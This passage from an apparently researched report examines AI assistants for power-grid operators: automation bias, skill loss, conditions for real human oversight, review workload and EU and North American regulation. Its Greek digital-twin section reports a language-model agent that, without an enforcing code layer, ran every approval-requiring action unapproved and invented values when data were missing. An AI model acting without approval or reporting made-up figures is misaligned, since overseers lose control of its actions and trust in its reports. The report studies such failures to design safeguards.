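This may have been good judgement, though it looks like under-use. ACAT identified equipment by number, while operators know substations by name, and it often favoured actions that did not match operating procedures. Wenskovitch and colleagues do not report how often following its recommendations would have produced a better result, so we cannot tell whether the engineer was too sceptical. They suggest that operators might need less mental effort if they could trust ACAT enough to carry out its recommendations quickly,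 but such trust would become over-reliance if the recommendations were poor.

Better evidence may come from a European research project, AI4REALNET (2026), which connects AI agents to a simulated grid and an interface for operators. According to CORDIS, the European Union's research database, its evaluation plan has 62 indicators and 12 scenarios, with protocols for measuring trust and workload. The plan includes simulated failures and cyberattacks, which researchers could use to give operators plausible but wrong advice and measure c directly. *Towards an AI assistant for power grid operators* (2020) had called for complete assistants that researchers could benchmark.

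### What studies of physicians add

Medicine has controlled studies of the kind that grid research lacks. Physicians, like operators, make consequential decisions from incomplete information, and many already use language models.

In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (2025), Qazi, Ali and colleagues gave six written cases, along with ChatGPT's recommendations, to 44 physicians in Pakistan who had completed 20 hours of training in the use of AI. For half of the physicians, the researchers put deliberate errors into three of the six recommendations. That group scored about 73% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with about 85% for the group that received only correct recommendations.

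The trial shows that wrong advice lowers performance even among people trained to expect mistakes. It does not show that they would have done better without ChatGPT, because both groups had its recommendations. Some of the difference between the groups may arise because the first group lacked correct advice on three cases. If that group scored 85% on the cases with correct advice, it must have scored about 61% on the others. These scores measure reasoning rather than the share of wrong advice corrected, but they suggest that physicians resist wrong advice better than the 20% in the example above implies.

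It is uncertain how far this applies to control rooms. The physicians read fixed cases on paper or a screen, while an operator has to watch a changing grid, which should make checking harder. But an operator can often test a proposal in a solver within seconds, and physicians have nothing comparable for a diagnosis. It is also easier to tell whether a proposal breaks a voltage or flow limit than whether a diagnosis fits the symptoms.

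Evidence on loss of skill comes from colonoscopy, an examination in which doctors look for growths in the bowel that could become cancer. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied 19 experienced doctors at four centres in Poland that had introduced AI to mark possible growths on the video. They compared 1,443 examinations done without AI, some before its introduction and some after. The share in which the doctor found at least one growth of the relevant type fell from 28.4% to 22.4%.

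This was an observational study, so changes in the patients or the doctors' workload could explain part of the decline. The AI was also not a language model, and spotting a growth on video is a visual skill that may fade faster than knowledge of a grid. The nearest equivalent in a control room is probably noticing an unusual pattern on a display, a task that alarm assistants would take over. The study suggests that operators could realistically lose skill within months, but it does not provide a usable estimate of how much.

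Other medical evidence favours assistants. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom et al., 2025) compared clinicians with and without a language-model assistant across 39,849 patient visits at clinics in Nairobi. The assistant reviewed clinicians' notes as they worked and warned them about possible mistakes. Clinicians with the assistant made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors. OpenAI, whose model the clinics used, took part in the study, so independent confirmation would be valuable.

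The Nairobi assistant commented on what the clinician had already written, while the physicians in Pakistan received recommendations to start from. This may partly explain the different results, although the studies differ in too many other ways to be sure. A clinician who has already formed a view can compare the warning with it. A grid assistant that tested an operator's own redispatch could offer the same advantage, but an operator in an emergency may want a proposal because they have no plan yet.

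### When many companies on one grid use AI

The studies so far look at individuals and the tools they use. Over-reliance could also have effects that appear only when many companies on the same grid adopt AI. Tapia, Colbert-Kelley and colleagues (2025) simulated such a grid in *AI-Enhanced Decision-Making Capabilities in a Noncooperative Social Welfare Optimization Game*, a working paper for RAND, an American research organisation. The paper has not been formally peer reviewed.

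The paper calls its players "operators", but they represent companies. Some generate electricity and choose how much to produce. Others, called load aggregators, choose how much to consume on behalf of groups of customers. Each company seeks its own advantage, and all of them pay a large penalty if total production and consumption do not match. At each step, the software picks one company at random, which chooses a new level. The probability that it chooses action a is

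Pr(a) = exp(T · u(a)) / Σ exp(T · u(a′))

where u(a) is the company's payoff from that action, T determines how strongly it prefers better payoffs, and the sum covers every action it can consider. Every company therefore makes a poor choice from time to time. Companies with AI can consider all possible levels of production or consumption, while those without it can consider only levels close to their current one.

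Tapia and colleagues ran 50 simulations of 1,000 steps for each level of adoption. With one AI-equipped company of each type, the grid's overall performance improved slowly towards its maximum. With three of each, it improved faster and mostly stayed there. With six, ten or twelve of each, it improved faster still, but more and more simulations later dropped to a much worse state.

The drop happens because a company with a wide choice of actions can make a very large mistake. The next company to act may be unable to compensate because it is the wrong type or its choices are too limited. Companies without AI steadied the grid, since their mistakes were small and others could easily correct them. The researchers also tried giving AI-equipped companies faster decisions, more reliable communications or a stronger tendency to choose the best action. None of these caused the same drop.

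This result depends heavily on the assumptions. In the simulation, AI gives a company more options but no better judgement in choosing among them, so the result mostly shows that large random mistakes are more dangerous than small ones. When the researchers restricted companies with AI to nearby actions too, performance became stable, though somewhat lower than when a few companies used AI without that restriction. The researchers could not fully reproduce the earlier model that theirs was based on. Their version could fall into the bad state even before they introduced any difference between companies with and without AI.

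The simulation also has no control room. Tapia and colleagues point out that a central authority able to coordinate several companies at once might recover from the drop. On a real grid, operators provide this coordination when they order several power plants to change their output. The simulation is therefore better evidence about companies acting in a market than about operators who follow an assistant.

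RAND's article for general readers claims more than the working paper supports. It says that companies without AI "struggled to make sense" of the others' unexpected moves, but the model does not simulate how companies interpret events. The same article describes a different RAND study, which modelled a very cold week in Europe. In that model, AI that adjusted the heating and cooling of large buildings more than doubled energy reserves and cut average costs by around 10%.

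The most useful lesson for grid companies is that a successful trial in one place may not predict what happens after wide adoption. Another reason for this, which the simulation leaves out, is that many control rooms might use the same language model. If two neighbouring control rooms use assistants that each err independently on 5% of events, both will be wrong on the same event 0.25% of the time. If both assistants share a model and its weakness, that figure could approach 5%. In 2003, neighbouring control rooms telephoned FirstEnergy about problems that its alarm screen wasn't showing. If all the control rooms had relied on the same faulty assistant, the callers might have told FirstEnergy that nothing was wrong.

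## What human oversight requires

A grid company that worries about over-reliance usually requires an operator to approve whatever the assistant proposes. Whether this prevents mistakes depends on the conditions in which the operator approves. An operator might check a proposed 20 MW redispatch by rerunning the contingency analysis, or might click "approve" without checking it while on the phone with a power plant.

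NERC's 2024 white paper warns that a human can be in the loop in name only, where the written procedure includes a person but in practice the software's output goes through unchanged. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) describes the worst form of this as an illusion of control, in which people are responsible for preventing harm but have no real means of doing so.

NERC also uses the idea of a "contract" between operator and machine. Because software cannot agree to terms, the grid company has to write them, setting out what the assistant does, what it must report and when the operator takes over. For the two parallel lines, the terms might require the assistant to rerun the contingency analysis every five minutes, give the age of its data, and report any run that fails to converge. The operator would compare breaker positions with SCADA before any redispatch, and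 return to the ordinary contingency display if no report arrived for ten minutes. FirstEnergy's operators had nothing like this in 2003. If a rule had required them to test the alarm screen after a set time without a new alarm, they might have found the failure well before 90 minutes had passed.

### Five conditions for a real check

*On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) treats reducing risk as the purpose of oversight. According to the paper, a person can reliably avert a risk only if some available action would avert it (causal power) and the person knows that the action is necessary (epistemic access), is able to carry it out (self-control), and wants to do so (fitting intentions).

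To oversee an AI assistant, a control room operator needs the authority to refuse its proposals, time to assess them, the competence to do so, evidence independent of the assistant, and a workable alternative. A grid company can inspect whether these conditions are met. The operator needs all five because, for example, having plenty of time does not help someone who has no way to tell whether a proposal is wrong.

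Operators have authority over a recommendation only if refusing it can change what happens. Sterz and colleagues use the term "pseudo-options" for choices that make no difference, such as a stop button that doesn't work. Refusing a redispatch would be a pseudo-option if every refusal went to a supervisor who routinely approved the redispatch anyway. Pressure can also weaken formal authority. Swissgrid, which runs the Swiss transmission grid, had a tool that recommended when to use control energy, the reserve power that corrects imbalances between supply and demand. Operators hardly used the tool. According to Swissgrid (2026), the project's teams then adopted a common goal of maximising its usage rate. The company doesn't report that anyone penalised a refusal, and the low usage may well have wasted money. But under a usage target, every refusal counts as a shortfall, even a correct one.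 A safer target would be the share of refusals that turned out to be right.

In the Spanish blackout, some plants tripped less than a tenth of a second apart, too quickly for an operator to check an AI's proposal between trips. It is harder to judge whether a deadline of several minutes leaves enough time. Suppose line A has tripped and the rules let line B run at 120% of its rating for 15 minutes. Redispatch takes ten minutes, so an operator who spends four minutes checking the AI's proposal has one minute left for everything else, including noticing the trip.

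An operator may have authority and time but lack the competence to use them. In the earlier feeder example, the assistant's switching order closed the tie switch too early. Although every step is on the screen, a newcomer who has approved many orders but never written one may confirm that each switch ends in the right position and miss the dangerous sequence.

Independent evidence comes from a source that could contradict the assistant. If the digital twin still contains the disconnected third line, the SCADA display or a call to the crew would reveal the mistake, but rerunning the contingency analysis in the twin would not. Two displays that read the same database count as one source. Even when operators have independent evidence, they may not use it. In 2003, FirstEnergy's operators received telephone calls from neighbouring control rooms and still missed the problem.

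The last condition, a workable alternative, was largely missing in Spain by 12:24. No new plant could start in time, and operators were already connecting reactors by hand. If an assistant had proposed a doubtful switching action then, operators who refused it would have had few other ways to control the rising voltage. Approval in such a situation is poor evidence that the operator thought the proposal was good.

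In *Don't blame me* (2026), 274 online participants monitored a simulated drone that ran into a critical situation. They then saw six possible actions, some of which an AI system had greyed out as unavailable. Participants left without a meaningful choice reported feeling less knowledgeable and less causally connected to the outcome. These are self-reports from people with no real drone at stake, but an operator who feels disconnected from the outcome may well check less carefully.

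### Checking time as a budget

Grid companies can plan time for checking an AI assistant's proposals as they plan for any other work on a shift. If the assistant makes ten proposals an hour and each takes four minutes to check, the operator spends 40 minutes checking. That leaves 20 minutes for telephone calls, alarms, the log and watching the grid. At 15 proposals an hour, checking would take the full hour.

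Even 40 minutes is optimistic, because proposals don't arrive at regular intervals. If they arrive at random and the operator checks them in order, the average wait before a check begins is

wait = ρ · t / (2 · (1 − ρ))

where t is the time per check and ρ the share of the hour that checking fills. With ten proposals an hour, ρ is two-thirds and the average wait is four minutes, so a decision comes eight minutes after the proposal on average. With 13 an hour, the wait rises to 13 minutes. This assumes that the operator has no other duties. It also leaves out bunching, which is worst after a fault. If five proposals arrive together, the operator decides on the last one 20 minutes later, by which time the grid has probably changed.

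Developers tend to count only the computing time and leave out the time operators spend checking the output. *Reinforcement Learning Based Power Grid Day-Ahead Planning and AI-Assisted Control* (2023) describes an assistant that recommends switching actions for the operator to evaluate and confirm. The paper argues that operators can consider these recommendations without losing valuable time because the assistant needs less than three seconds. If an operator spends four minutes checking a recommendation, the check takes more than 80 times as long as the computation.

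A grid company can shorten each check by showing the evidence next to the proposal. For the 20 MW redispatch, the evidence would be the SCADA flows on both lines, their ratings, the breaker positions and the solver's result for each contingency. The company can also stop the assistant from making unnecessary proposals. Beyond that, it has to decide which proposals get less than a full check.

| Assistant's output | Check by the operator | Reason |
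|---|---|---|
| Switching order near a crew, disconnection of customers, redispatch to restore N-1 security | Full check every time | A mistake can injure someone or cause an outage before anyone corrects it |
| Draft log entries, summaries of closed incidents, flags on outage requests due in several weeks | Random sample | Mistakes are cheap, and later reviews can still find them |
| Emergency plan that engineers approved in advance | Check that the plan fits the current grid | Engineers have already tested the action itself |
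| New emergency plan that nobody can test before the deadline | The assistant should not propose it unasked | Approval would be a guess |

If three of the ten hourly proposals need a full check and the operator samples one of the other seven, checking takes 16 minutes instead of the 40 needed to check all ten. Someone off shift could do the sampling, which would save the operator another four minutes.

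Gaube and colleagues distinguish real-time oversight, which corrects single outputs before they do harm, from systemic oversight, which looks for patterns over days or weeks and changes the system. Sampling is a form of systemic oversight, unlike checking each proposal. A sample can show that the assistant often gets substation names wrong, but it won't stop a particular bad log entry. The sample also has to be large enough. If 5% of summaries contain an error, a random sample of 20 has only a 64% chance of including at least one bad summary (1 − 0.95²⁰). A reviewer has to read 59 summaries to raise that chance to 95%.

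According to *Real-time Curative Actions for Power Systems via Online Feedback Optimization* (2022), the European grid code permits temporary overloads after a contingency if the grid company has defined remedial actions in advance. Operators choose these actions from long experience or from a library of solved cases. An AI assistant could search that library in seconds, and the operator would only have to confirm that the case it found has the same lines in service and similar flows to the current grid.

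The paper instead proposes an automatic controller that works out such actions after the contingency, on the expectation that operators will need them more often and that they will get more complicated. This may be better for some overloads, but the controller would act without the operator's approval.

In an unforeseen emergency that no prepared plan fits, an operator may want ideas, and an assistant that refused to give any would be unhelpful. It could suggest ideas, label them as untested, and meanwhile run whatever studies the operator asks for.

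### The Greek digital-twin experiment

All of this assumes that the software actually waits for approval. In September 2026, an experiment on a digital twin of the Greek transmission network tested a way to enforce that. Mylonas, Foti and Varvarigos (2026), in *A Governance-Aware Large Language Model Orchestrated Agentic Digital Twin*, put a layer of ordinary code between the language model and the grid software. The model can only propose tool calls, and the layer applies four rules to them:

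- Only tools on a fixed list can run.
- No request can use more than a set number of steps, normally five.
- No action with side effects can run until the operator approves it.
- Every number in an answer must come from the grid software's results, and the layer itself inserts it, with its unit, variable and time.

When the model proposes an action that needs approval, the layer stops and issues a single-use code tied to that user, session, tool and exact set of arguments. An approval to study the loss of line A therefore cannot start a study of line B. The operator approves by clicking a prompt, and a chat message does not count. The code expires after five minutes by default, so with the eight-minute average from the queue above, many codes would expire before the operator got to them. This would be a nuisance, but it would also prevent an operator from approving an action meant for a grid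 that has since changed.

Under the rule on numbers, the model receives each result with a label, such as F1, and writes the label where the number should go. The layer then replaces the label with the value. If the model writes a number itself, the layer withholds the answer and shows a plain summary of the results instead.

The researchers wrote 118 tasks, including looking up measurements, running power flows, requesting actions that need approval, and dealing with malformed requests, missing data and failed services. They ran each task five times with Mistral-Nemo, a small open model, for a total of 590 runs. The model selected the right tool in 96.5% of the runs where tool selection applied and completed the task in 93.7% of all runs. The four rules held in all 590 runs and in all 1,416 runs of a separate comparison across four open models, including when the inputs were hostile.

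If n independent runs show no violation, the compliance rate is at least 0.05^(1/n) with 95% confidence, or 99.8% for 1,416 runs. The runs weren't independent, because they repeated the same tasks and only 87 of the 118 requests had distinct wording. Mylonas and colleagues therefore apply the figure only to their benchmark. Ordinary code enforces the rules whatever the language model writes, which is a better reason to expect them to hold.

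They then removed the layer and ran the tasks three times with the same model:

| Result | With the layer | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Runs that needed approval and went ahead without it | 0 of 45 | 45 of 45 |
| Answers whose figures all had support in the results | 199 of 199 | 107 of 273 (39.2%) |
| Right tool selected, ordinary tasks | 96.8% | 95.2% |
| Ordinary tasks completed | 92.5% | 47.3% |

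The model chose tools about as well without the layer, so the loss came after that step. Without the layer, the model ran every action that should have waited. The 39.2% is harder to interpret because removing the layer took away several protections. When the researchers switched off only the summaries of results and the check on numbers, 93.2% of answers to numerical tasks still had support. The comparison is good evidence for the whole package but does not show that any one part provides most of the benefit.

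The enforcement is also cheap. It added 12 to 16 milliseconds to a request, while the language model itself took nearly two seconds.

The experiment tests whether the software requests approval, but not whether operators approve wisely, because a test program played the operator and gave every approval. In three runs, the model sought approval for a study with one line out of service when the task specified two. This satisfied the approval rule, but an operator who approved the request without reading it would have received a study of the wrong contingency. The only actions that required approval were a simulated line outage and two kinds of forecast, none of which moved a breaker on a real grid.

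In another 11 runs, the model chose the wrong tool or arguments, for example by retrieving a forecast of generation instead of demand or running the power flow for the neighbouring hour. All 11 answers passed the rule on numbers because the figures were real results of the wrong query. Each answer named the tool and its arguments, so an attentive operator could have spotted the mistake. Mylonas and colleagues next plan to study whether operators spot such mistakes, using a simulated control room where the same people work with and without the assistant.

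### Measures to improve the operator's judgement

Grid companies can help operators judge a proposal in several ways, but no published trial has tested any of them with grid operators and a language model.

The assistant could show how uncertain it is, but this helps only if the stated uncertainty matches how often the assistant is wrong, and software often estimates this poorly. PNNL's *An Electric Grid That Thinks Ahead* (2024) describes a machine-learning algorithm trained on data from the grid that covers most of eastern North America. Scores that included the judgement of human experts predicted some of the algorithm's behaviour that its own confidence scores did not. The article gives 85% as both the algorithm's reliability and its confidence, which are different things, so readers cannot tell how much the two differed.

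Another method, conformal prediction, gives a set of possible answers that contains the right one with a chosen probability, such as 95%. The software can go ahead if the set has one member, but a person chooses if it has several. Sterz and colleagues cite research in which people made more accurate decisions on certain tasks when they could choose only from such a set. The guarantee depends on new cases resembling those used to calibrate it, so it would be weakest in an ice storm, when operators need it most. Sterz and colleagues find that, in general, adding confidence scores has had inconsistent benefits.

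Showing sources is simpler. An operator can compare "demand forecast, 18:00" with the question and see at once whether the assistant used the right hour. Opening a cited procedure and reading the paragraph takes longer, so the answer should display the relevant sentence.

A grid company could also have operators make their own judgment before seeing the assistant's. The clinic trial in Nairobi, where the assistant commented on what clinicians had already written, gives some support for this. This approach takes more time, because the operator does the whole job before getting any help, so it suits outage planning better than emergencies. During a shift, the assistant might achieve part of the effect by quickly asking which line is limiting the transfer before it shows a redispatch. An operator who can't answer would discover a gap in their understanding of the situation.

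TenneT's GridOptions tool offers operators several strategies. According to *GridOptions Tool*, these strategies differ in how they trade physical security against complexity, and they improve on the ones operators already knew. *A Conceptual Framework for AI-based Decision Systems in Critical Infrastructures* (2025) classes this arrangement as full human control with AI assistance. But all the strategies come from the same program and the same forecast. If the forecast is wrong, they may all be wrong in the same way, so operators still need independent evidence.

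Simulator training could include deliberate errors in the assistant's advice, both to give operators practice in catching them and to measure c, the share of wrong advice that operators correct. An operator who catches 12 of 20 planted errors could have a true rate anywhere from about 36% to 81%, so a grid company would have to combine results from many sessions. The errors should be rare, because operators who expect one in every exercise will search harder than they would on a quiet night shift. The physicians in Pakistan had 20 hours of training in AI and still did worse when its advice was wrong, so training alone is unlikely to be enough.

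Researchers have already built suitable test environments. *Analyzing Operator States and the Impact of AI-Enhanced Decision Support* (2024) compared groups with and without AI suggestions in a simulated control room for a formaldehyde plant. Participants who agreed with a suggestion had to acknowledge it before following it. This shows that they noticed the suggestion, but not that they assessed it. For grids, *A Methodology for Evaluating Operator Usage of Machine Learning Recommendations* describes how PNNL measures trust and workload when operators receive advice on contingencies. Deliberately including errors in that advice would show whether the operators' trust was justified.

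To counter the loss of skill, operators could regularly work some ordinary shifts without the assistant and practice handling rare emergencies in a simulator. Nobody has published evidence on how often grid operators would need to do this, so any schedule would begin as a guess. The grid company could also use the unassisted shifts to measure how well operators perform alone, and schedule more practice if that performance declined from year to year.

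Before showing operators the assistant's advice, a grid company can run it in the background. The software records what it would have proposed while operators work as usual, and engineers compare its proposals with the operators' decisions. This cannot mislead an operator, and it is the least expensive way to estimate how often the advice is right. Its main weakness is that it captures few unusual events. If one decision in 100 is made during such an event, 1,000 recorded decisions will include about ten. If the advice is right in five of those, its true success rate could be anywhere from 19% to 81%. Replaying past storms and faults would add cases faster. Engineers would also have to test unused proposals in a digital twin, since a proposal that differs from the operator's decision is not necessarily wrong.

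A silent trial also can't measure how the advice changes operators' behaviour. To measure that, the company has to show operators the advice on randomly chosen shifts and withhold it on the others. The trial should last months, because operators may check the advice carefully in the first week but much less after a long run of good advice. *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure* (2026) recommends ways to design such trials, in which people use an algorithm repeatedly.

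Finally, operators need something to fall back on when the assistant fails. In the Greek experiment, the model without the layer invented values in all 30 runs when data were missing. With the layer, it handled missing data correctly in 94% of runs and reported a failed service every time. The tests did not cover a failure of the layer itself. Every few minutes, a separate program could send the assistant a question with a known answer and raise an alarm if the reply is wrong or late. The ordinary displays and solvers have to keep working without the assistant, and operators have to know the state of the grid well enough to take over.

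### When review slows action or becomes ritual

Some engineers would say that requiring an operator's approval is often not worth the effort, and Swissgrid's experience supports them. Its tool for control energy began as decision support, but operators hardly used it, partly because it took too much time. The company brought interns into the control room to help. Between January and May 2025, it turned the tool into an autopilot that predicts the need for control energy, selects the cheapest offers and activates them. Operators now check the results regularly instead of approving each step. A four-minute check would also make it hard for assistants to speed up decisions in critical moments, as ERCOT hopes they will.

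The other objection is that review becomes a formality, because an operator who has approved several hundred good proposals has learned that reading them makes no difference. Sterz and colleagues report the stronger criticism that human oversight may mainly serve to make imperfect AI systems look legitimate. They also note the irony that companies introduce such systems to improve on human decisions and then rely on the same humans to catch the systems' mistakes. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) reports that research on older automation describes a trade-off between automation bias and operators doing everything themselves. An approval rule does not remove this trade-off.

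The critics are right about some tasks, such as managing control energy. This is a narrow problem with numerical inputs, and a poor choice will often only cost money. Engineers can test the software on years of past data, and operators can review its results in aggregate. Swissgrid's design is reasonable, although its account gives no figures for costs or errors before and after the change to support its claim of success. That doesn't justify giving a language model the same freedom, because an assistant that takes free text isn't limited to one job and may propose anything from a log entry to cutting off power. For actions that could injure a crew or disconnect a city, a few minutes' delay for human review is usually acceptable. Where it isn't, engineers should prepare the action in advance or automate it with software they can test.

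It is easier to detect that operators are approving proposals out of habit than to prevent it. Picault and Goubet list traceability among the requirements for agents that run grid studies, and a grid company can use a log of approvals to check for this habit. If a switching order takes at least 30 seconds to read and the typical approval comes after four seconds, operators are usually not reading the whole order. The refusal rate is also useful. Suppose a silent trial found that 5% of proposals were wrong, and operators now refuse 0.5%. Even if every refusal is correct, they are catching only one error in ten. A company that finds such numbers should cut the number of proposals or add staff. Until the numbers improve, it should not count approval as a safeguard when it decides what the assistant may do.

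## Responsibility, law and regulation

Suppose line A trips at 18:02 and the operator asks the assistant how long line B can stay overloaded. The assistant gives the 15-minute limit from a withdrawn procedure, but the current limit is five minutes. The operator starts a ten-minute redispatch. At 18:09 line B sags into a tree and the whole city loses power. With the right limit, the operator could have disconnected 20 MW of customers within five minutes and kept the other 100 MW supplied.

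Investigators would want to know who had the authority to make the decision, who is legally liable for it, and whether anyone can reconstruct how it was made. The answers may involve different people.

The grid company gives the operator on shift, not the AI assistant, the authority to act. But the company's own rules can weaken that authority. If operators need a supervisor's permission to disconnect customers, the decision is only partly theirs.

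Civil liability usually falls on the company, since employers are generally liable for their employees' mistakes at work. Customers may still get nothing, because many American utilities' terms of service exclude claims for outages caused by ordinary negligence. After New York City's 1977 blackout, a grocery chain had to prove gross negligence to recover its losses from Consolidated Edison. It did so, and the state's highest court upheld the verdict in *Food Pageant v. Consolidated Edison* (1981). During the emergency, a dispatcher at the regional power pool had telephoned the company's operator and urged him to disconnect customers, but the operator did not do so in time. A court could well treat a warning from an AI assistant in the same way, so a company that logs its operators' refusals also needs to log their reasons.

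The supplier may share the liability, depending on its contract and local law. A European Union directive on product liability, which member states must put into national law by 9 December 2026, counts software as a product. Suppliers remain responsible for defects that their later updates introduce. The directive covers injury and damage to private property but not a factory's lost production, so it would not cover most of the cost of a blackout.

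### What a usable record holds

Reconstruction, which most utilities could not manage according to Wilden's expert, depends on what the software saved at the time. A usable record needs at least five parts:

| Part | What to save | What it would settle in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Data seen | Measurements with time stamps, version of the network model, retrieved documents with their dates of validity | Whether the current procedure was available to the assistant |
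| Model version | The language model, its instructions and settings, and the versions of its tools | Whether anything had changed since the last test |
| Tool calls | Every request, its arguments, the result and any error | Whether the search excluded withdrawn documents |
| Advice shown | The exact text and figures on the screen, and when they appeared | Whether the operator could see the procedure's date |
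| Operator's choice | The action, its time and the reason | Whether the operator relied on the 15 minutes or had other grounds |

Investigators can't reliably recover an unsaved answer by asking the question again, because developers usually build some randomness into language models and the same question can produce different answers. If the assistant gives the wrong limit in one run out of five, investigators who repeat the question five times will get five correct answers about 33% of the time (0.8⁵). They might then conclude that the operator misread the screen.

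Asking the assistant to explain an answer afterwards does not help much either, because the explanation is new text that may have little to do with what produced the answer.

The operator's reason for a decision is the hardest part of the record to collect, because operators don't have time to write a paragraph while a line is overloaded. A recorded telephone call or a short spoken note would often be enough, and for routine approvals the operator could pick a reason from a list. The company should keep later additions separate from the original record, since people who know how a decision turned out tend to remember their reasons differently.

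Companies also have to keep records long enough for an investigation. The expert panel on the Iberian blackout published its final report about 11 months after the event. A company would normally preserve its data after a blackout that large, but it may delete its records before anyone notices a pattern of small mistakes.

### When an assistant is high-risk in the European Union

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, puts its heaviest duties on "high-risk" systems. Annex III of the Act lists high-risk uses, including AI systems intended as safety components in the supply of electricity. The Act defines a safety component as one that performs a safety function or whose failure endangers people's health and safety or property.

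The second half of that definition, read literally, covers much control-room software. The Act's introductory text is narrower. It describes safety components of infrastructure as systems that directly protect the infrastructure, people or property but aren't necessary for the infrastructure to function, such as systems that monitor water pressure. It also excludes components used solely for cybersecurity.

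Classification depends on the intended purpose stated in the supplier's instructions and sales material. An exemption covers systems that pose no significant risk, for example because they only do a narrow procedural task or prepare material for a person's assessment. A supplier that relies on it must document why. The table applies these tests to three kinds of assistant. The classifications are a reading of the Act's text, and a regulator or court might disagree.

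| Assistant | Probable class | Main reason | What could change the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Procedure chatbot | Not high-risk | It finds text that a person then reads | Use for emergency limits during a shift |
| Alarm filter | High-risk if it hides alarms about limits or danger | A hidden alarm can leave people or equipment unprotected | Leaving every alarm in view and only changing the order |
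| Switching adviser | High-risk if it plans steps near crews | A wrong step can kill someone | Use only for cost-saving proposals that other software checks |

The chatbot is the clearest case in ordinary use, but not in the example above, where its answer determined how long an overloaded line stayed in service. If the supplier sold it for office research and the grid company put it in the control room, the company may have changed the chatbot's intended purpose. Under the Act, a company that makes a system high-risk in this way takes on the supplier's duties. Few grid companies are prepared for these duties, which include writing the technical documentation and assessing whether the system complies.

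The alarm filter resembles the water-pressure example most closely. A supplier could argue that the original alarm system still performs the safety function and the filter only makes it easier to read. That argument is plausible if operators can still see every alarm at a glance, but weak if they have to open another screen to find an N-1 violation the filter has hidden.

The supplier of the switching adviser probably cannot avoid the high-risk rules by arguing that an operator approves every step. The Act covers systems that make recommendations as well as those that act, and an adviser exists to influence the decision. The narrower introductory text gives the supplier a better argument, because an adviser built to restore power quickly does not "directly protect" anyone. But if the adviser can recommend energising a line where a crew is working, the danger is direct enough that a cautious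 supplier would treat the system as high-risk.

### Article 14 and the delay to December 2027

Article 14 of the Act requires suppliers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. These people must be able to understand the system's limits, notice malfunctions, interpret its output correctly, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. They must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, which the article names, especially when a system provides information or recommendations for a person's decision.

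For an AI tool that advises on switching, the supplier might meet these requirements by showing breaker positions beside each step and including a working refusal button. A separate article requires the grid company to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

The word "aware" is the weak point, because a company could teach operators about automation bias and have them sign a form without ever measuring how many wrong proposals they catch. Training did not fully protect the physicians in Pakistan from wrong advice. Article 14 also requires oversight to be effective, so a regulator could demand evidence from tests with operators, but the article sets no minimum share of wrong proposals that operators must catch.

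High-risk systems must log events automatically, and companies that use them must keep the logs for at least six months. Six months would have been too short for the Iberian blackout investigation if nobody had set the data aside. The general logging rule does not specifically require companies to save an operator's reason for a decision.

Suppliers must report serious incidents to the authorities, within two days if the incident is a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. It is unclear how this applies to blackouts. A city that gets its power back after two hours has had a serious disruption, but hardly an irreversible one. (Deaths and serious damage to property require a report in any case.)

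These duties were to apply from 2 August 2026. An amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, entered into force on 27 July 2026 and postponed the duties for Annex III systems to 2 December 2027, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026). In general, the Act does not apply the duties to systems that are already on the market when the duties begin, unless their design later changes significantly. A grid company that buys an assistant in 2027 could therefore avoid the duties for years if replacing the language model does not count as a significant change.

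A 2017 EU regulation on transmission system operation already requires European grid companies to maintain N-1 security and to train and certify their real-time operators. These duties apply whether or not a company uses an AI assistant.

### Certified operators and mandatory standards in North America

In the United States, the federal energy regulator must approve NERC's reliability standards. According to *Comments of the North American Electric Reliability Corporation*, filed with the Department of Energy in April 2024, more than 1,800 registered organisations have to document their compliance with over 100 standards. NERC's 2024 white paper on AI is not a standard, so no company has to follow it. Its 2026 guidelines on large loads, such as data centres, cover AI as a source of demand rather than as a tool for operators.

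Several older standards do not mention AI but still apply to an assistant. One of them, PER-003, requires companies that run transmission or balance supply and demand in a region to staff their real-time desks with certified operators, who have passed an examination. An assistant cannot be certified, so it cannot fill one of those positions.

Under TOP-001, a company that runs transmission must act to keep its part of the grid reliable, either directly or by instructing others. Recipients must comply with an instruction unless doing so is physically impossible or would violate safety, equipment or legal requirements. A now-retired standard explicitly required companies to give operators the responsibility and authority to act in real time. Companies now mostly set this out in their own documents, so a company that introduces an AI assistant should check that no new approval step contradicts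 those documents.

Certification tests what operators can do without AI software. In its comments, NERC suggested that AI tools could let less experienced operators do the work of senior ones, which would ease a shortage of skilled staff. This helps while the tool works. When it fails, the operator is still certified but may never have done the harder task alone. NERC called its list of possible uses preliminary and said in a footnote that it had drawn partly on AI-generated information.

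Standards can address specific software failures. TOP-010, for example, requires an independent check that alerts operators when the alarm processor stops working. FirstEnergy's operators had no such warning in 2003. If operators come to see alarms mainly through their company's AI assistant, the same check should cover the assistant. The standard may already require this, depending on whether the assistant counts as part of the alarm processor.

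NERC's cybersecurity standards, known as CIP (critical infrastructure protection), begin with a list of computer systems, and most of the standards don't apply to systems outside it. A system usually belongs on the list if its failure or misuse could harm the operation of the grid within 15 minutes. Genie's nightly reports would probably not meet this test. The chatbot in the example arguably does, because the city lost power seven minutes after it gave its answer at 18:02, though a company could reply that the chatbot could affect the grid only through the operator.

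Federal law also excludes local distribution from NERC's jurisdiction. An assistant that redispatches generators on the transmission system falls within that jurisdiction, but one that orders switching on a neighbourhood feeder generally does not, even though the feeder switching may be more dangerous to a line crew.

### When the supplier changes the model

Version 4 of CIP-010 requires companies to keep a baseline for each of their important systems, listing the operating system, installed software and its versions, custom software, open network ports and security patches. They must authorise and document any change from this baseline.

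Suppose that the operator's assistant is version 4.2 of a program that calls a language model in the supplier's data centre. On Monday the assistant reports that line B would carry 120 MW "against a rating of 100 MW". On Tuesday the supplier replaces the model, and the assistant reports only that line B "would take over the full 120 MW". When the company compares the system with its baseline, it finds no change, because the program is still version 4.2 with the same ports and patches. But the assistant's answer no longer includes the rating that showed the operator the line would be overloaded.

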